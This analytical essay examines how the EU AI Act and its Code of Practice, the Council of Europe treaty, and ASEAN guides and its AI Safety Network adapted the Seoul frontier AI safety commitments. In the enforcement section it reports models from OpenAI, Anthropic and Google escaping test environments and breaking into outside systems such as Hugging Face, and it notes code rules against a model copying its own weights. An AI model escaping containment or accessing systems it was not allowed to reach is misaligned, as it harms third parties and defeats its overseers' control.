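The second set of drafters may also read the original. A ministry that consults the Seoul text directly can restore what the regional organization left out, so losses need not accumulate.

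### The Cambridge study of 327 documents

Comparing texts element by element is slow, so researchers with hundreds of documents usually compare themes instead. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), a University of Cambridge study, examines 327 policy documents and press releases on AI from 2015 to 2024. Of these, 72 are from Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies, 85 from ASEAN, 99 from the African Union and 71 from the G20 group of major economies.

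A large language model did the initial coding, attaching short labels to passages. The researchers checked the quotations by hand, grouped the labels into themes, and mapped which forums shared which themes. They counted a theme as present in a forum if it came up there at least eight times.

All four forums shared ten themes: digital transformation, the digital economy, transformative AI, gender equality, policy development, education and skills, international cooperation, work and labour, climate and environmental policy, and AI strategy and policy. Some are so broad that almost any collection of AI policy documents would contain them. The threshold of eight mentions is also easier to reach in the African Union's 99 documents than in the G20's 71.

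Safety is not among the ten themes, or among the forty that the study charts. The closest theme is "AI Risks", which is in the top fifteen only for the African Union, with 19 mentions, and the G20, with 14. The African Union's documents mention digital transformation 66 times. ASEAN and APEC must each have mentioned AI risks fewer than eight times, since the theme is not on the study's list of themes shared by three forums. Anything published before May 2024 could not have responded to the Seoul commitments, so these low counts do not mean that ASEAN and APEC considered the commitments and set them aside.

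### Do shared themes lead to equal outcomes?

Turobov and colleagues draw a much larger conclusion from the documents, which is that different rules or institutions can achieve the same result. They call this functional equivalence, and bias is their clearest example. APEC recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out systems under a regulator's supervision. ASEAN says those who deploy AI should have safeguards against discriminatory decisions. The African Union promises to close social gaps, and G20 culture ministers call for representative data. According to the study, the tools differ, but "the safety outcome is the same".

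In this passage, safety means that AI does not worsen inequality, which is an important aim but very different from withholding a dangerous model. The evidence also consists of statements of intent. The study has no figures on how often AI systems in any of the four groups made biased decisions before or after the policies. A sandbox might expose a lending program that treats women unfairly, while a pledge to narrow the gap between cities and rural areas might not affect that program. In Winston's terms, the documents show that the forums name the same problem and perhaps share a value, but not that their different behaviours work equally well.

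Some of the quotations, even if accurate, do not establish that a mechanism exists. The study's example of transparency in the African Union is a sentence from a concept note that says AI must be "ethical, trustworthy, safe and inclusive" and fit African culture. That sentence does not require anyone to disclose or explain anything. The study says ASEAN mandates disclosure, but its source is a definition in a voluntary guide. It also treats ASEAN's "sectoral audits" as equivalent to the EU's data protection law, although its appendix quotes nothing about an ASEAN audit and its sample includes no EU documents. Elsewhere it counts seven Latin American countries as members of APEC, when only Chile, Mexico and Peru belong.

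Turobov and colleagues change what they mean by equivalence when they discuss data. The African Union wants states to control the data produced on their territory, while APEC and the G20 want data to cross borders. Turobov and colleagues accept that nobody could merge these positions into one framework, but they call them equivalent because each solves its own members' problem. They also write that the function of security "changes by region" and take this as a further demonstration of functional equivalence. But two policies with different functions are not functionally equivalent. If a policy only has to suit the region that chose it, hardly any policy could fail the test.

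The study reasonably answers the objection that regional frameworks lack enforcement. A government without trained staff cannot carry out complex safety checks, however strict the law, so training may achieve more than penalties. Turobov and colleagues suggest that regional forums can, through training, reach higher compliance than strict regimes that are never implemented. This may be true, but they give no compliance rates.

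The study also proposes a better test than the one it applies. When two governments negotiate, each should show that its mechanisms achieve similar outcomes. For frontier safety, one could submit the same models to both systems and check whether each detects the same dangerous abilities and keeps the same models off the market. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Pragmatic pluralism* (2025), a web summary of the study, already credits the forums with a practical approach to "achieving shared AI safety outcomes", but functional equivalence remains a hypothesis without such a test.

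### What text comparison can and cannot detect

The Cambridge team had tried out its coding method a year earlier. In *Using ChatGPT for Thematic Analysis*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2024) used a customized version of ChatGPT to produce more than 700 labels from 63 UN documents and press releases. It made an error about once every 15 to 20 documents. Sometimes it invented a quotation from its own summary of the text, and sometimes it chose the wrong label, such as "AI Governance" for a passage about design. At that rate, it would have made about 16 to 22 errors in the 327 documents before anyone checked its work. The researchers also found its labels more descriptive than interpretive.

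Another study, *Leveraging large language models for thematic analysis* (Wen, Clough and Paton, 2025), compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with human coders on material from Tearfund, a British charity. Agreement was between 0.61 and 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Both studies used models that are now well out of date, and current ones probably do better. Checking quotations by hand does not reveal passages the model missed, because those produce no quotation to check. An analyst looking for a missing stop condition has to search for it by name.

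An older technique, topic modelling, sorts documents by finding words that tend to occur together. In the UN documents from 2019, for example, one group included "system", "military" and "weapons", and the researchers labelled it security and military applications. Before running such a model, researchers usually remove common words that seem to carry little meaning, and standard English lists of these include "not" and "should". Without them, a rule against deploying dangerous models looks much like advice on deploying them, so topic modelling is a poor way to tell what a document requires.

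Grouping policy documents by topic can give a useful picture of priorities. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) describes earlier research that grouped twelve national AI strategies this way, and another project that found significant differences in priorities between China, the EU and the United States. Because the twelve strategies were among the first that governments published, they dealt more with leadership in innovation. Readers who compare strategies can therefore mistake a difference in date for a difference between countries.

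*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) scores how policy documents divide their emphasis among competing priorities, and checks the scores against keywords, topic models and measures of similarity in meaning. The results agreed, which is good evidence that the scores measure emphasis reliably. But emphasis doesn't show what a document requires, since a document can devote ten pages to safety without requiring anything, and a single sentence in a statute can prohibit a release. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) uses topic modelling and close reading to identify how policy instruments above the national level define success. This comes closer to measuring outcomes, but it doesn't show whether the stated goals were met.

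*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on the second transmission, from region to country. It compares each country's AI strategy with its region's strategy. The match was closest in the African Union. EU members were close to the regional strategy on regulation and economic priorities but diverged on human-centric values. Results for the Nordic and Baltic countries were mixed.

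A regional text can closely match national ones without having shaped them. Egypt and Rwanda, for example, had published their own AI policies before the African Union adopted its continental strategy in 2024, so their policies may have influenced the strategy instead. A regional strategy may also match its members' policies because it is general enough for all of them to agree with. Telling these explanations apart requires checking which texts came first and whether later ones took specific provisions from them, such as a threshold or a duty to report.

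## What did European bodies do with the commitments?

The order of events is easier to establish for the EU than for the African Union. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the member states added them in negotiations that ended in December 2023, a few weeks after the Hiroshima code and the Bletchley summit. The member states gave the Act final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul commitments were announced, so it cannot have borrowed from them. If the commitments shaped EU policy, they did so through the Code of Practice, a guide for companies on complying with the Act, which independent experts finished in July 2025.

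In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy called for developers to regulate themselves through codes of conduct, while the European Parliament wanted binding rules. The resulting law sets a few short duties and leaves most of the detail to a voluntary code.

### The AI Act's duties for models

The Act places some duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, such as publishing a summary of the training data. *Article 55* adds stricter ones for models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes specifically from a model's "high-impact capabilities" and has a significant effect on the EU market, because the model is widely used or because it could harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model has such capabilities if it is at least as capable as the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition is almost the same as the Seoul definition of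 frontier models, and both may come from the Bletchley Declaration, which has similar wording.

Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act uses computing power as a stand-in. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would reach that total in 10²⁵ ÷ (10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, the provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics, and the Commission can amend the criteria as the technology develops. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

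A developer can calculate the number of operations before training ends, and the figure does not depend on tests the company chose. The presumption also continues to apply to a model after better ones appear, whereas an overtaken model no longer counts as frontier under the Seoul definition. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, because a developer with a more efficient training method could build a dangerous model below the threshold, and the Commission would have to notice it.

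Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intruders. The Act therefore turns much of the Seoul package into law, but it sets no levels of intolerable risk and does not tell companies when to stop. Instead, the Commission, as regulator, can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

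### The six elements in the Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk and contains all six elements of the Seoul commitments.

| Element | Safety and security chapter | Change from Seoul |
|---|---|---|
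| Risk assessment | Light tests throughout a model's life and a full assessment before release, always covering four named risks | More precise |
| Risk thresholds | Measurable tiers with a safety margin | More precise, but companies still set them |
| Mitigation | Safeguards robust enough to resist deliberate attacks | Slightly more precise |
| Stop condition | Proceed only if the risks are "acceptable" | Extended to recalls, but less blunt about development |
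| Security of model weights | A minimum attacker to defend against and a list of measures | Much more precise |
| Disclosure with outside scrutiny | Full reports to the regulator, outside evaluators by default, public summaries where necessary | Stronger towards the regulator, weaker towards the public |

The stop condition is in Measure 4.2, under which signatories "will only proceed" with developing a model, making it available on the market or using it if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably will be soon, signatories must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. Where necessary, they must also keep the model off the market, restrict it or recall it. The measure covers signatories' internal use of their own models, which the Seoul text does not mention. But the Seoul promise "not to develop or deploy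 a model or system at all" was plainer. Measure 4.2's general rule covers development, but its list of specific steps does not include halting a training run.

The code makes no exception for a company whose competitors keep going. Anthropic signed it in 2025 and in February 2026 dropped its own promise to pause, citing less careful rivals. As a signatory, it has apparently still agreed to Measure 4.2. But each company decides which risks are acceptable, so a signatory could relax its criteria and continue. It would have to justify the new criteria, explain the change in a log, and give an unredacted copy within five business days to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

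Every company must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the harmful manipulation of many people or of important decision-makers. For each risk, the company defines tiers by what a model can do, including at least one that its model has not reached. It then leaves a safety margin to allow for problems such as tests that miss some of a model's capabilities. It must also estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, but a verbal rating such as "moderate" is enough. Ministers in Seoul had agreed to develop shared thresholds, and the EU could have written some into the code, but it left that work to the companies.

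The code makes outside evaluation the default, whereas the Seoul companies promised to explain how outsiders take part, "if at all". Signatories of the code must have qualified independent evaluators test a model unless it is about as safe as one already assessed, or unless they search early and cannot find anyone suitable. After release, they must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators for their findings, and they can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

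The public gets less information than the AI Office. Companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. Mistral, one of the companies without a published safety framework, has signed the code. It may have given a framework to the AI Office, but outsiders would not necessarily know.

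The code requires companies to protect model weights against at least a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no prior access to the company. Companies must also guard against insiders, including a model that tries to copy its own weights. The code does not name states, though they could fall under "other expected threat actors". A model is exempt if someone has already published the weights of a more capable one, so as open models improve, companies will have to protect fewer closed models.

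The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A company has two days if its model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, counted from when it learns that its model was involved. No deadline is longer than California's usual limit, but only the one for critical infrastructure is shorter than New York's.

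### Product safety, fundamental rights and precaution

Much of the vocabulary comes from EU product law. Since the 1980s, manufacturers have been able to sell toys, machinery and many other goods throughout the EU if they meet common safety requirements, which they usually do by following a technical standard. The Act treats AI models similarly. A provider "places" a model on the market, monitors it afterwards and may have to recall it. Under Article 55, a provider that complies with a European standard is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. A provider that follows neither a standard nor an approved code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance. Putting frontier safety into product law gave it a regulator and penalties, which the Seoul commitments lacked.

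The EU also tied the norm to its Charter of Fundamental Rights. The definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, and a violation of EU laws that protect them can count as a serious incident. The code also invokes the precautionary principle, familiar from EU environmental policy. The principle applies particularly where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment, as they often are for loss of control.

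The EU came close to meeting Acharya's conditions for localization. It had a strong body of law with a visible gap, since the 2021 proposal did not cover general-purpose models. It also had credible insiders. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired one of the drafting groups, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian who led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired another. In Acharya's cases, ASEAN made foreign norms less demanding when it adapted them, but the EU mostly made the commitments more demanding.

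### Drafts and signatures

The drafters said the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) mainly streamlined, clarified and simplified the text. Earlier drafts had required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but the third draft moved it to a list of risks to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei, objected that this made the protection of rights optional.

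The final code keeps the shorter mandatory list, which is closer to the severe risks that companies discussed in Seoul than to the broad list in the Hiroshima code. Companies must draw on examples such as discrimination and threats to privacy when they look for further risks, but they need not conclude that their model poses any of them. Here the drafters trimmed a European priority to fit the imported norm, which is the opposite of what localization theory predicts.

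Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, were among the first to sign the code. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission now lists 21 signatories of the whole code, plus xAI, which accepted only the safety and security chapter. Nine of the sixteen companies that made the Seoul commitments have accepted that chapter. The other seven, Meta, Inflection AI, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute, Naver, Samsung and Zhipu, have not. No large Chinese developer is on the list.

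Meta refused to sign the code, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Companies do have an incentive to sign, because the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) promises signatories less administrative work and says that enforcement will focus on whether they follow the code. But Meta has the same legal duties as signatories and faces the same maximum fine.

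### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. Its amendment to the AI Act took effect in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or borrowers. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The amendment also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

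The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later, both as planned. The EU thus delayed its rules for AI applications but left the duties closest to the international safety norms unchanged. A likely reason is that the high-risk rules affect thousands of European businesses, while the duties for models with systemic risk affect a handful of developers, most of them American. National authorities were also less prepared. By March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single contact point for market surveillance, a step due the previous August.

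### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office started with few people. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. That month OpenAI confirmed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Google reported a similar incident in September.

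On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to reply.

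The Commission's public statements grew sharper in September. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier: in extreme cases, "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission also admitted OpenAI had not filed a required report on an incident in May, when OpenAI models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service.

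Whether the Act covers such incidents is disputed because its rules for AI build on product law. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" built around placing things on the market, while some of the models in question were still in testing. The Commission replies that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

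The Act's text supports both sides on whether the duty to assess and mitigate risks begins before a model's release. As reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55*, the duty covers risks that "may stem from the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use, which would make little sense if it began only at release. However, the duty falls on a "provider", which the Act defines as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers could argue that an escaped agent turns a laboratory test into a real-world one, although the drafters were probably thinking of planned trials. The Commission has published guidelines on how it reads the rules for these models, but its *General FAQ* says that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of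 Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The code may help the Commission here because signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to manage risks during development, before release. But the code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act's legal reach. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin raised a different problem with Soares. A provider threatened with a market restriction can say it has shut the model down and now uses another. He suggested that regulators spell out the safeguards they could demand, such as cutting off internet access until a company has fixed the problem.

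Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that in October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. By 6 December it was assessing their replies, and Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month. Four months of enforcement have produced questions and warnings, but no formal investigation of either company yet. Under the Seoul commitments, however, nobody could have required the companies to answer.

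### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the EU, drafted a treaty instead. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. Once in force, it binds the states that ratify it.

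The convention's wording is much more general than the code's. States must adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and require testing before first use "as appropriate". The text has no risk thresholds and no rules on the security of model weights. Each state must also assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This is the nearest thing to a stop condition, and a state can comply by making the assessment, even if it bans nothing.

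The range of countries in the negotiations helps explain this. Besides the Council's members and the EU, eleven other countries took part, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, and the Council wanted them to join the treaty. The hardest question was whether the treaty should cover private companies. The United States wanted it to apply to public authorities, and to companies only if a state chose to include them. The European Commission and many civil society groups wanted companies covered.

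The compromise obliges every party to address the risks from private companies but lets it choose how. A party declares either that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies or that it will take other suitable measures. The second option gives a government much freedom, since it could cite existing laws or perhaps voluntary commitments like those made in Seoul. This clause matters more for frontier safety norms than any other in the treaty, because most of the conduct they address takes place inside companies.

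Governments also secured exemptions for their own activities. A party need not apply the convention to work that protects its national security interests, though this work must still comply with international law, including human rights law. National defence is outside the treaty. Civil society groups opposed the national security exemption, but the EU was poorly placed to resist it because its own AI Act also excludes military and national security uses. Research and development are exempt too, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention might therefore cover a test in which an agent breaks into another organization's systems.

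Parties report to a conference of the parties, which can make recommendations but cannot fine anyone. The convention is therefore high on obligation and low on precision and delegation, the three scales used by Abbott and colleagues. The EU's code is formally voluntary, but it is precise and backed by a regulator, so it probably constrains a developer more.

The convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. A year after it opened for signature, no signatory had ratified it. The EU plans to carry out its obligations mainly through the AI Act, so the treaty would change little for developers there. It could matter more in countries without such a law, if their governments choose to apply it to companies.

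## What did ASEAN do with the commitments?

Unlike the EU, ASEAN cannot turn the safety commitments into law and enforce them against companies. Its members, eleven since Timor-Leste joined in October 2025, decide by consensus, and no ASEAN body can fine a developer or take a model off the market. Between February 2024 and October 2025, the members adopted two guides, a roadmap and a declaration on AI, none of them binding.

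ASEAN published its first guide after the Hiroshima code and the Bletchley Declaration but three months before the Seoul commitments, so the guide cannot have been a response to Seoul. It draws more on a similar framework for companies that Singapore's government published in 2019.

### The guides and the roadmap

In *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, ASEAN secretary-general Kao (2026) called the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics a "baseline standard" for the region. The guide is for organizations that design, develop or deploy "traditional" AI, such as software that sorts loan applications. It does not cover military uses.

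An organization that follows the guide first decides who is responsible for AI internally. It then estimates how likely a system is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be, and chooses how closely people should be involved. Someone may approve each decision, supervise the system and step in when necessary, or let it run alone. A shop might let software recommend shoes unsupervised, while a hospital would want a doctor to approve a diagnosis. The organization also checks its data, monitors the system in use and tells customers they are dealing with AI. The guide's worked examples include Gojek, an Indonesian ride-hailing company, and UCARE.AI, a Singaporean firm that estimates hospital bills.

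This is a sensible procedure for a company that uses AI, but the Seoul commitments apply to companies that make models. A bank in Jakarta that rents access to an American model can decide how far to rely on it, but cannot test the model without its safeguards, secure the weights or cancel the next training run.

In 2025 ASEAN approved an expanded guide on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or sound. It covers risks such as convincing errors, disinformation, deepfakes, fraud, breaches of copyright and privacy, and bias. Much of its advice is for governments. It recommends incident reporting, third-party testing and ways to mark AI-generated content, and it encourages research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. It also has a passage on frontier and systemic risks, but this is advice like the rest of the guide, so a developer that ignores it violates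 no ASEAN rule.

The ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap (2025–2030) is for member states and, according to Kao, gives them practical tools for implementing responsible AI. ASEAN has thus shifted its attention from companies towards governments, which makes sense because it cannot give companies orders.

The table compares the two guides with the Seoul commitments.

| Element | Nearest provision in ASEAN's guides | Change from Seoul |
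|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Estimate the probability and severity of harm from an application | Kept, but applied to uses of AI instead of models |
| Risk thresholds | Closer human involvement in riskier decisions | Reinterpreted; no risk counts as intolerable |
| Mitigation | Human oversight, data checks, marks on AI-generated content | Kept, mostly for everyday harms |
| Stop condition | People can intervene, or the system can disengage safely, if it makes unsafe decisions | Dropped for development and release |
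| Security of model weights | Protection against attacks such as tampering with data or extracting personal information | Weakened to general cybersecurity |
| Disclosure with outside scrutiny | Information for users, and advice on third-party tests and incident reports | Kept as advice |

In the guides, the provision on disengaging comes closest to the stop condition. It covers systems already running, such as a self-driving car that endangers pedestrians. The Seoul promise applies earlier, when a company decides whether to release a model or build it at all.

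ASEAN's emphasis on fraud and deepfakes is reasonable. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that people in East and Southeast Asia lost between $18 billion and $37 billion to scams in 2023, and cheap voice and video imitation makes such scams easier. Fraud and deepfakes also overlap with two of the four mandatory risks in the EU's code, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The guides do not focus on the other two, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control.

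ASEAN's officials sometimes use stronger language about severe risks than its texts do. In an earlier speech in Shanghai, which Bernama covered in *ASEAN To Establish AI Safety Initiative*, Kao worried about misinformation, deepfakes and cybersecurity breaches, but also about autonomous agents that lack ethical reasoning. In July 2026 he told another Shanghai audience of a consensus that AI "must not surpass or replace humans". Taken literally, this would be a stricter limit than anything in the Seoul commitments, and developers have already crossed it in some fields, including parts of mathematics. Kao probably meant that people should stay in control, but he attached no test or duty to the principle.

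### Malaysia and the AI Safety Network

The declaration is closer to the summit norms, at least in name. On 26 October 2025, at a summit in Kuala Lumpur, ASEAN's leaders adopted a Declaration on the Establishment of an ASEAN AI Safety Network (AI SAFE). AI SAFE appears to be modeled on the international network of safety institutes that governments agreed on in Seoul, rather than on the promises that companies made there. The Sun's *ASEAN AI Safety Network to debut at October 2025 summit* (2025) quotes Kao saying that AI SAFE "aligns with global calls for an international network" on AI safety risks.

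Acharya's four stages of localization fit the history of AI SAFE fairly well, although there is little evidence of the first stage, resistance. In 2023 the EU sent officials to several Asian countries to argue for rules like its own, and ASEAN chose a voluntary guide instead. Members had little reason to resist AI SAFE itself, since Malaysia did not ask them to abandon any existing practice. They also had a reason to want it, because their guides recommended testing and incident reports but many members had few people who could do this work.

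Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN in 2025, was the insider proponent. MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025) describes how the government prepared the proposal. ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the project in Bangkok in January 2025. The Malaysia Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution then carried out a feasibility study and consulted the other members. MyDIGITAL, an agency of the digital ministry, hosts the centre, which also belongs to the World Economic Forum's worldwide group of such centres. The centre therefore played a role like that of the ASEAN-ISIS think tanks in the early 1990s.

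Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, hosted the summit. Other ASEAN officials had regarded him as an agent of the West in the 1990s, but this time he proposed nothing intrusive. According to MyDIGITAL, he presented AI SAFE as a product of ASEAN's collective resolve to build ethics, safety and good governance into the use of AI. Malaysia listed AI SAFE among its "priority economic deliverables" for the year, which tied safety to the growth that every member wanted.

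ASEAN began by grafting the commitments onto its existing institutions and priorities. AI SAFE is to support two existing groups, the meeting of senior digital officials and a working group on AI governance, and to follow the two guides and the roadmap. In the opening lines of their declaration, the leaders reaffirm their interest in "unlocking the significant potential" of AI while mitigating its risks (ASEAN, 2025).

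CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, written for civil society groups, gives the fullest account of what ASEAN cut from the commitments. The network, AI SAFE, is voluntary, non-binding and respectful of national sovereignty. It will share knowledge, coordinate research, and help develop national and regional safeguards. The British and Singaporean institutes test models themselves, but CADE doesn't mention AI SAFE testing models or having a right to obtain them from developers. The risks that concern the leaders are misinformation, fraud, cross-border harm, and uneven technical capacity, though the last is more a reason to have a network than a danger of AI.

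The leaders also added civil society as a partner, alongside academia and industry. This is unusual for an organization that removed outside inspection when it adopted common security in the 1990s. However, a place in discussions does not let civil society groups examine a model or a ministry's records.

Amplification has started in speeches, such as the one in Shanghai where Kao called AI SAFE the "world's first regionally endorsed AI Safety Network". CADE reports that ASEAN hopes for a larger role in global AI governance. Acharya would also look for a change in what ASEAN does, which depends on whether the network starts work.

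### Has ASEAN set up the network?

The start date has slipped. In August 2025 officials expected the initial rollout by early 2026. In October Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, promised a headquarters in Kuala Lumpur early the next year, according to The Star's *Asean AI Safety Network regional HQ to be established in KL* (2025). The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026) reports that ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the declaration in January and that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur. In July, nine months after the declaration on its establishment, Kao said that AI SAFE "will be formally established within this year". It is unclear whether ASEAN had formally established it by early December 2026.

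Location is the only main practical question with a clear answer. MyDIGITAL expected Malaysia to host a permanent secretariat. The leaders left the funding model and operating rules to their ministers, and Malaysia was to prepare a formal proposal. In January the ministers endorsed the declaration, which their leaders had already adopted, but the endorsement did not settle who would pay. If Malaysia covers most of the costs, the network will depend on the Malaysian government's budget and its continued interest after its year as chair.

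The delay alone is weak evidence of decoupling, or adoption on paper only, because eleven governments need time to agree on staff, money and rules. But decoupling would look much the same at this point. Decoupling would become more likely if the secretariat opened and then only held conferences, and less likely if members used it to test a model together or exchange incident reports.

### A binding agreement on the digital economy

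ASEAN does sometimes bind its members. On 14 November 2026, the day before the leaders' summit in Manila opened, ministers signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA). Cepeda (2026), in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, calls it the group's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy. It sets common rules for digital trade, data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI. It enters into force 180 days after signing, which would be 13 May 2027, and replaces a 2019 agreement on electronic commerce.

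DEFA might make AI safety a legal duty, but the members signed it before publishing the text. MyDIGITAL had linked it to AI SAFE and to cooperation on "safe and secure AI systems", and Kao said its provisions on AI would prepare the way for regulation. Singapore's trade ministry had expected the text to be published at the signing. However, 蕃新聞's *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (2026), a report on a Taiwanese news site, noted on 19 November that sources checked on 15 November gave no treaty text or specific obligations. Labour groups in the Philippines criticized the lack of transparency and asked for public consultations, according to the Daily Tribune's *DEFA*.

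The official summaries suggest that any duty on AI safety is weak. When the negotiations ended in May, ASEAN (2026) published a summary that mentions AI only as an example of an emerging technology. The summary also mentions online safety, but alongside cybersecurity, so it probably means protecting people from scams and hackers. Nuval (2026), in *Newly inked ASEAN agreement promises 'more seamless, secure, interconnected' digital market*, lists AI as a way to encourage innovation and prepare economies for new opportunities and challenges.

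A binding treaty can also contain a soft clause on AI. In the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Singapore, New Zealand and Chile signed in 2020, governments "shall endeavour" to promote frameworks for the safe and responsible use of AI. A government could hardly breach that clause except by making no effort. The EU-ASEAN Business Council (2025), which represents European companies, recommended that ASEAN's negotiators draw on this agreement. If they did, DEFA's clause on AI safety would rank low on obligation even though the treaty as a whole ranked high.

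Another part of DEFA could make outside scrutiny harder. *ASEAN Set To Sign Digital Economy Agreement In November* (Abu Hassan, 2026) cites Singapore's trade ministry on new provisions to protect source code. In other trade agreements, such provisions stop a government from demanding a foreign company's code as a condition of selling software in the country, often with an exception for regulators. A safety evaluator usually needs access to the model more than to the code, and it is debatable whether model weights count as source code. But if DEFA's final wording is broad and has no exception for regulators, it could still give a developer grounds to refuse an inspection.

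DEFA also lets members move at different speeds. Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister, told Cepeda that countries ready for a project can begin, and others can join later. For example, members willing to let data cross borders in one sector could do so among themselves, subject to safeguards for privacy, business confidentiality and national security. ASEAN has long used this approach for economic commitments. It could work for AI safety too, since three or four members could start testing models together without waiting for the rest.

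The main AI text planned for the leaders in Manila was about AI adoption. Kao had announced a declaration on AI-powered growth for small firms, with an action plan on skills and readiness, and support from public-private partnerships. It is uncertain whether the leaders adopted the declaration on schedule. Singapore, which chairs ASEAN in 2027, intends to continue the work. *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026) reports plans for shared AI tools and easier use of data across borders.

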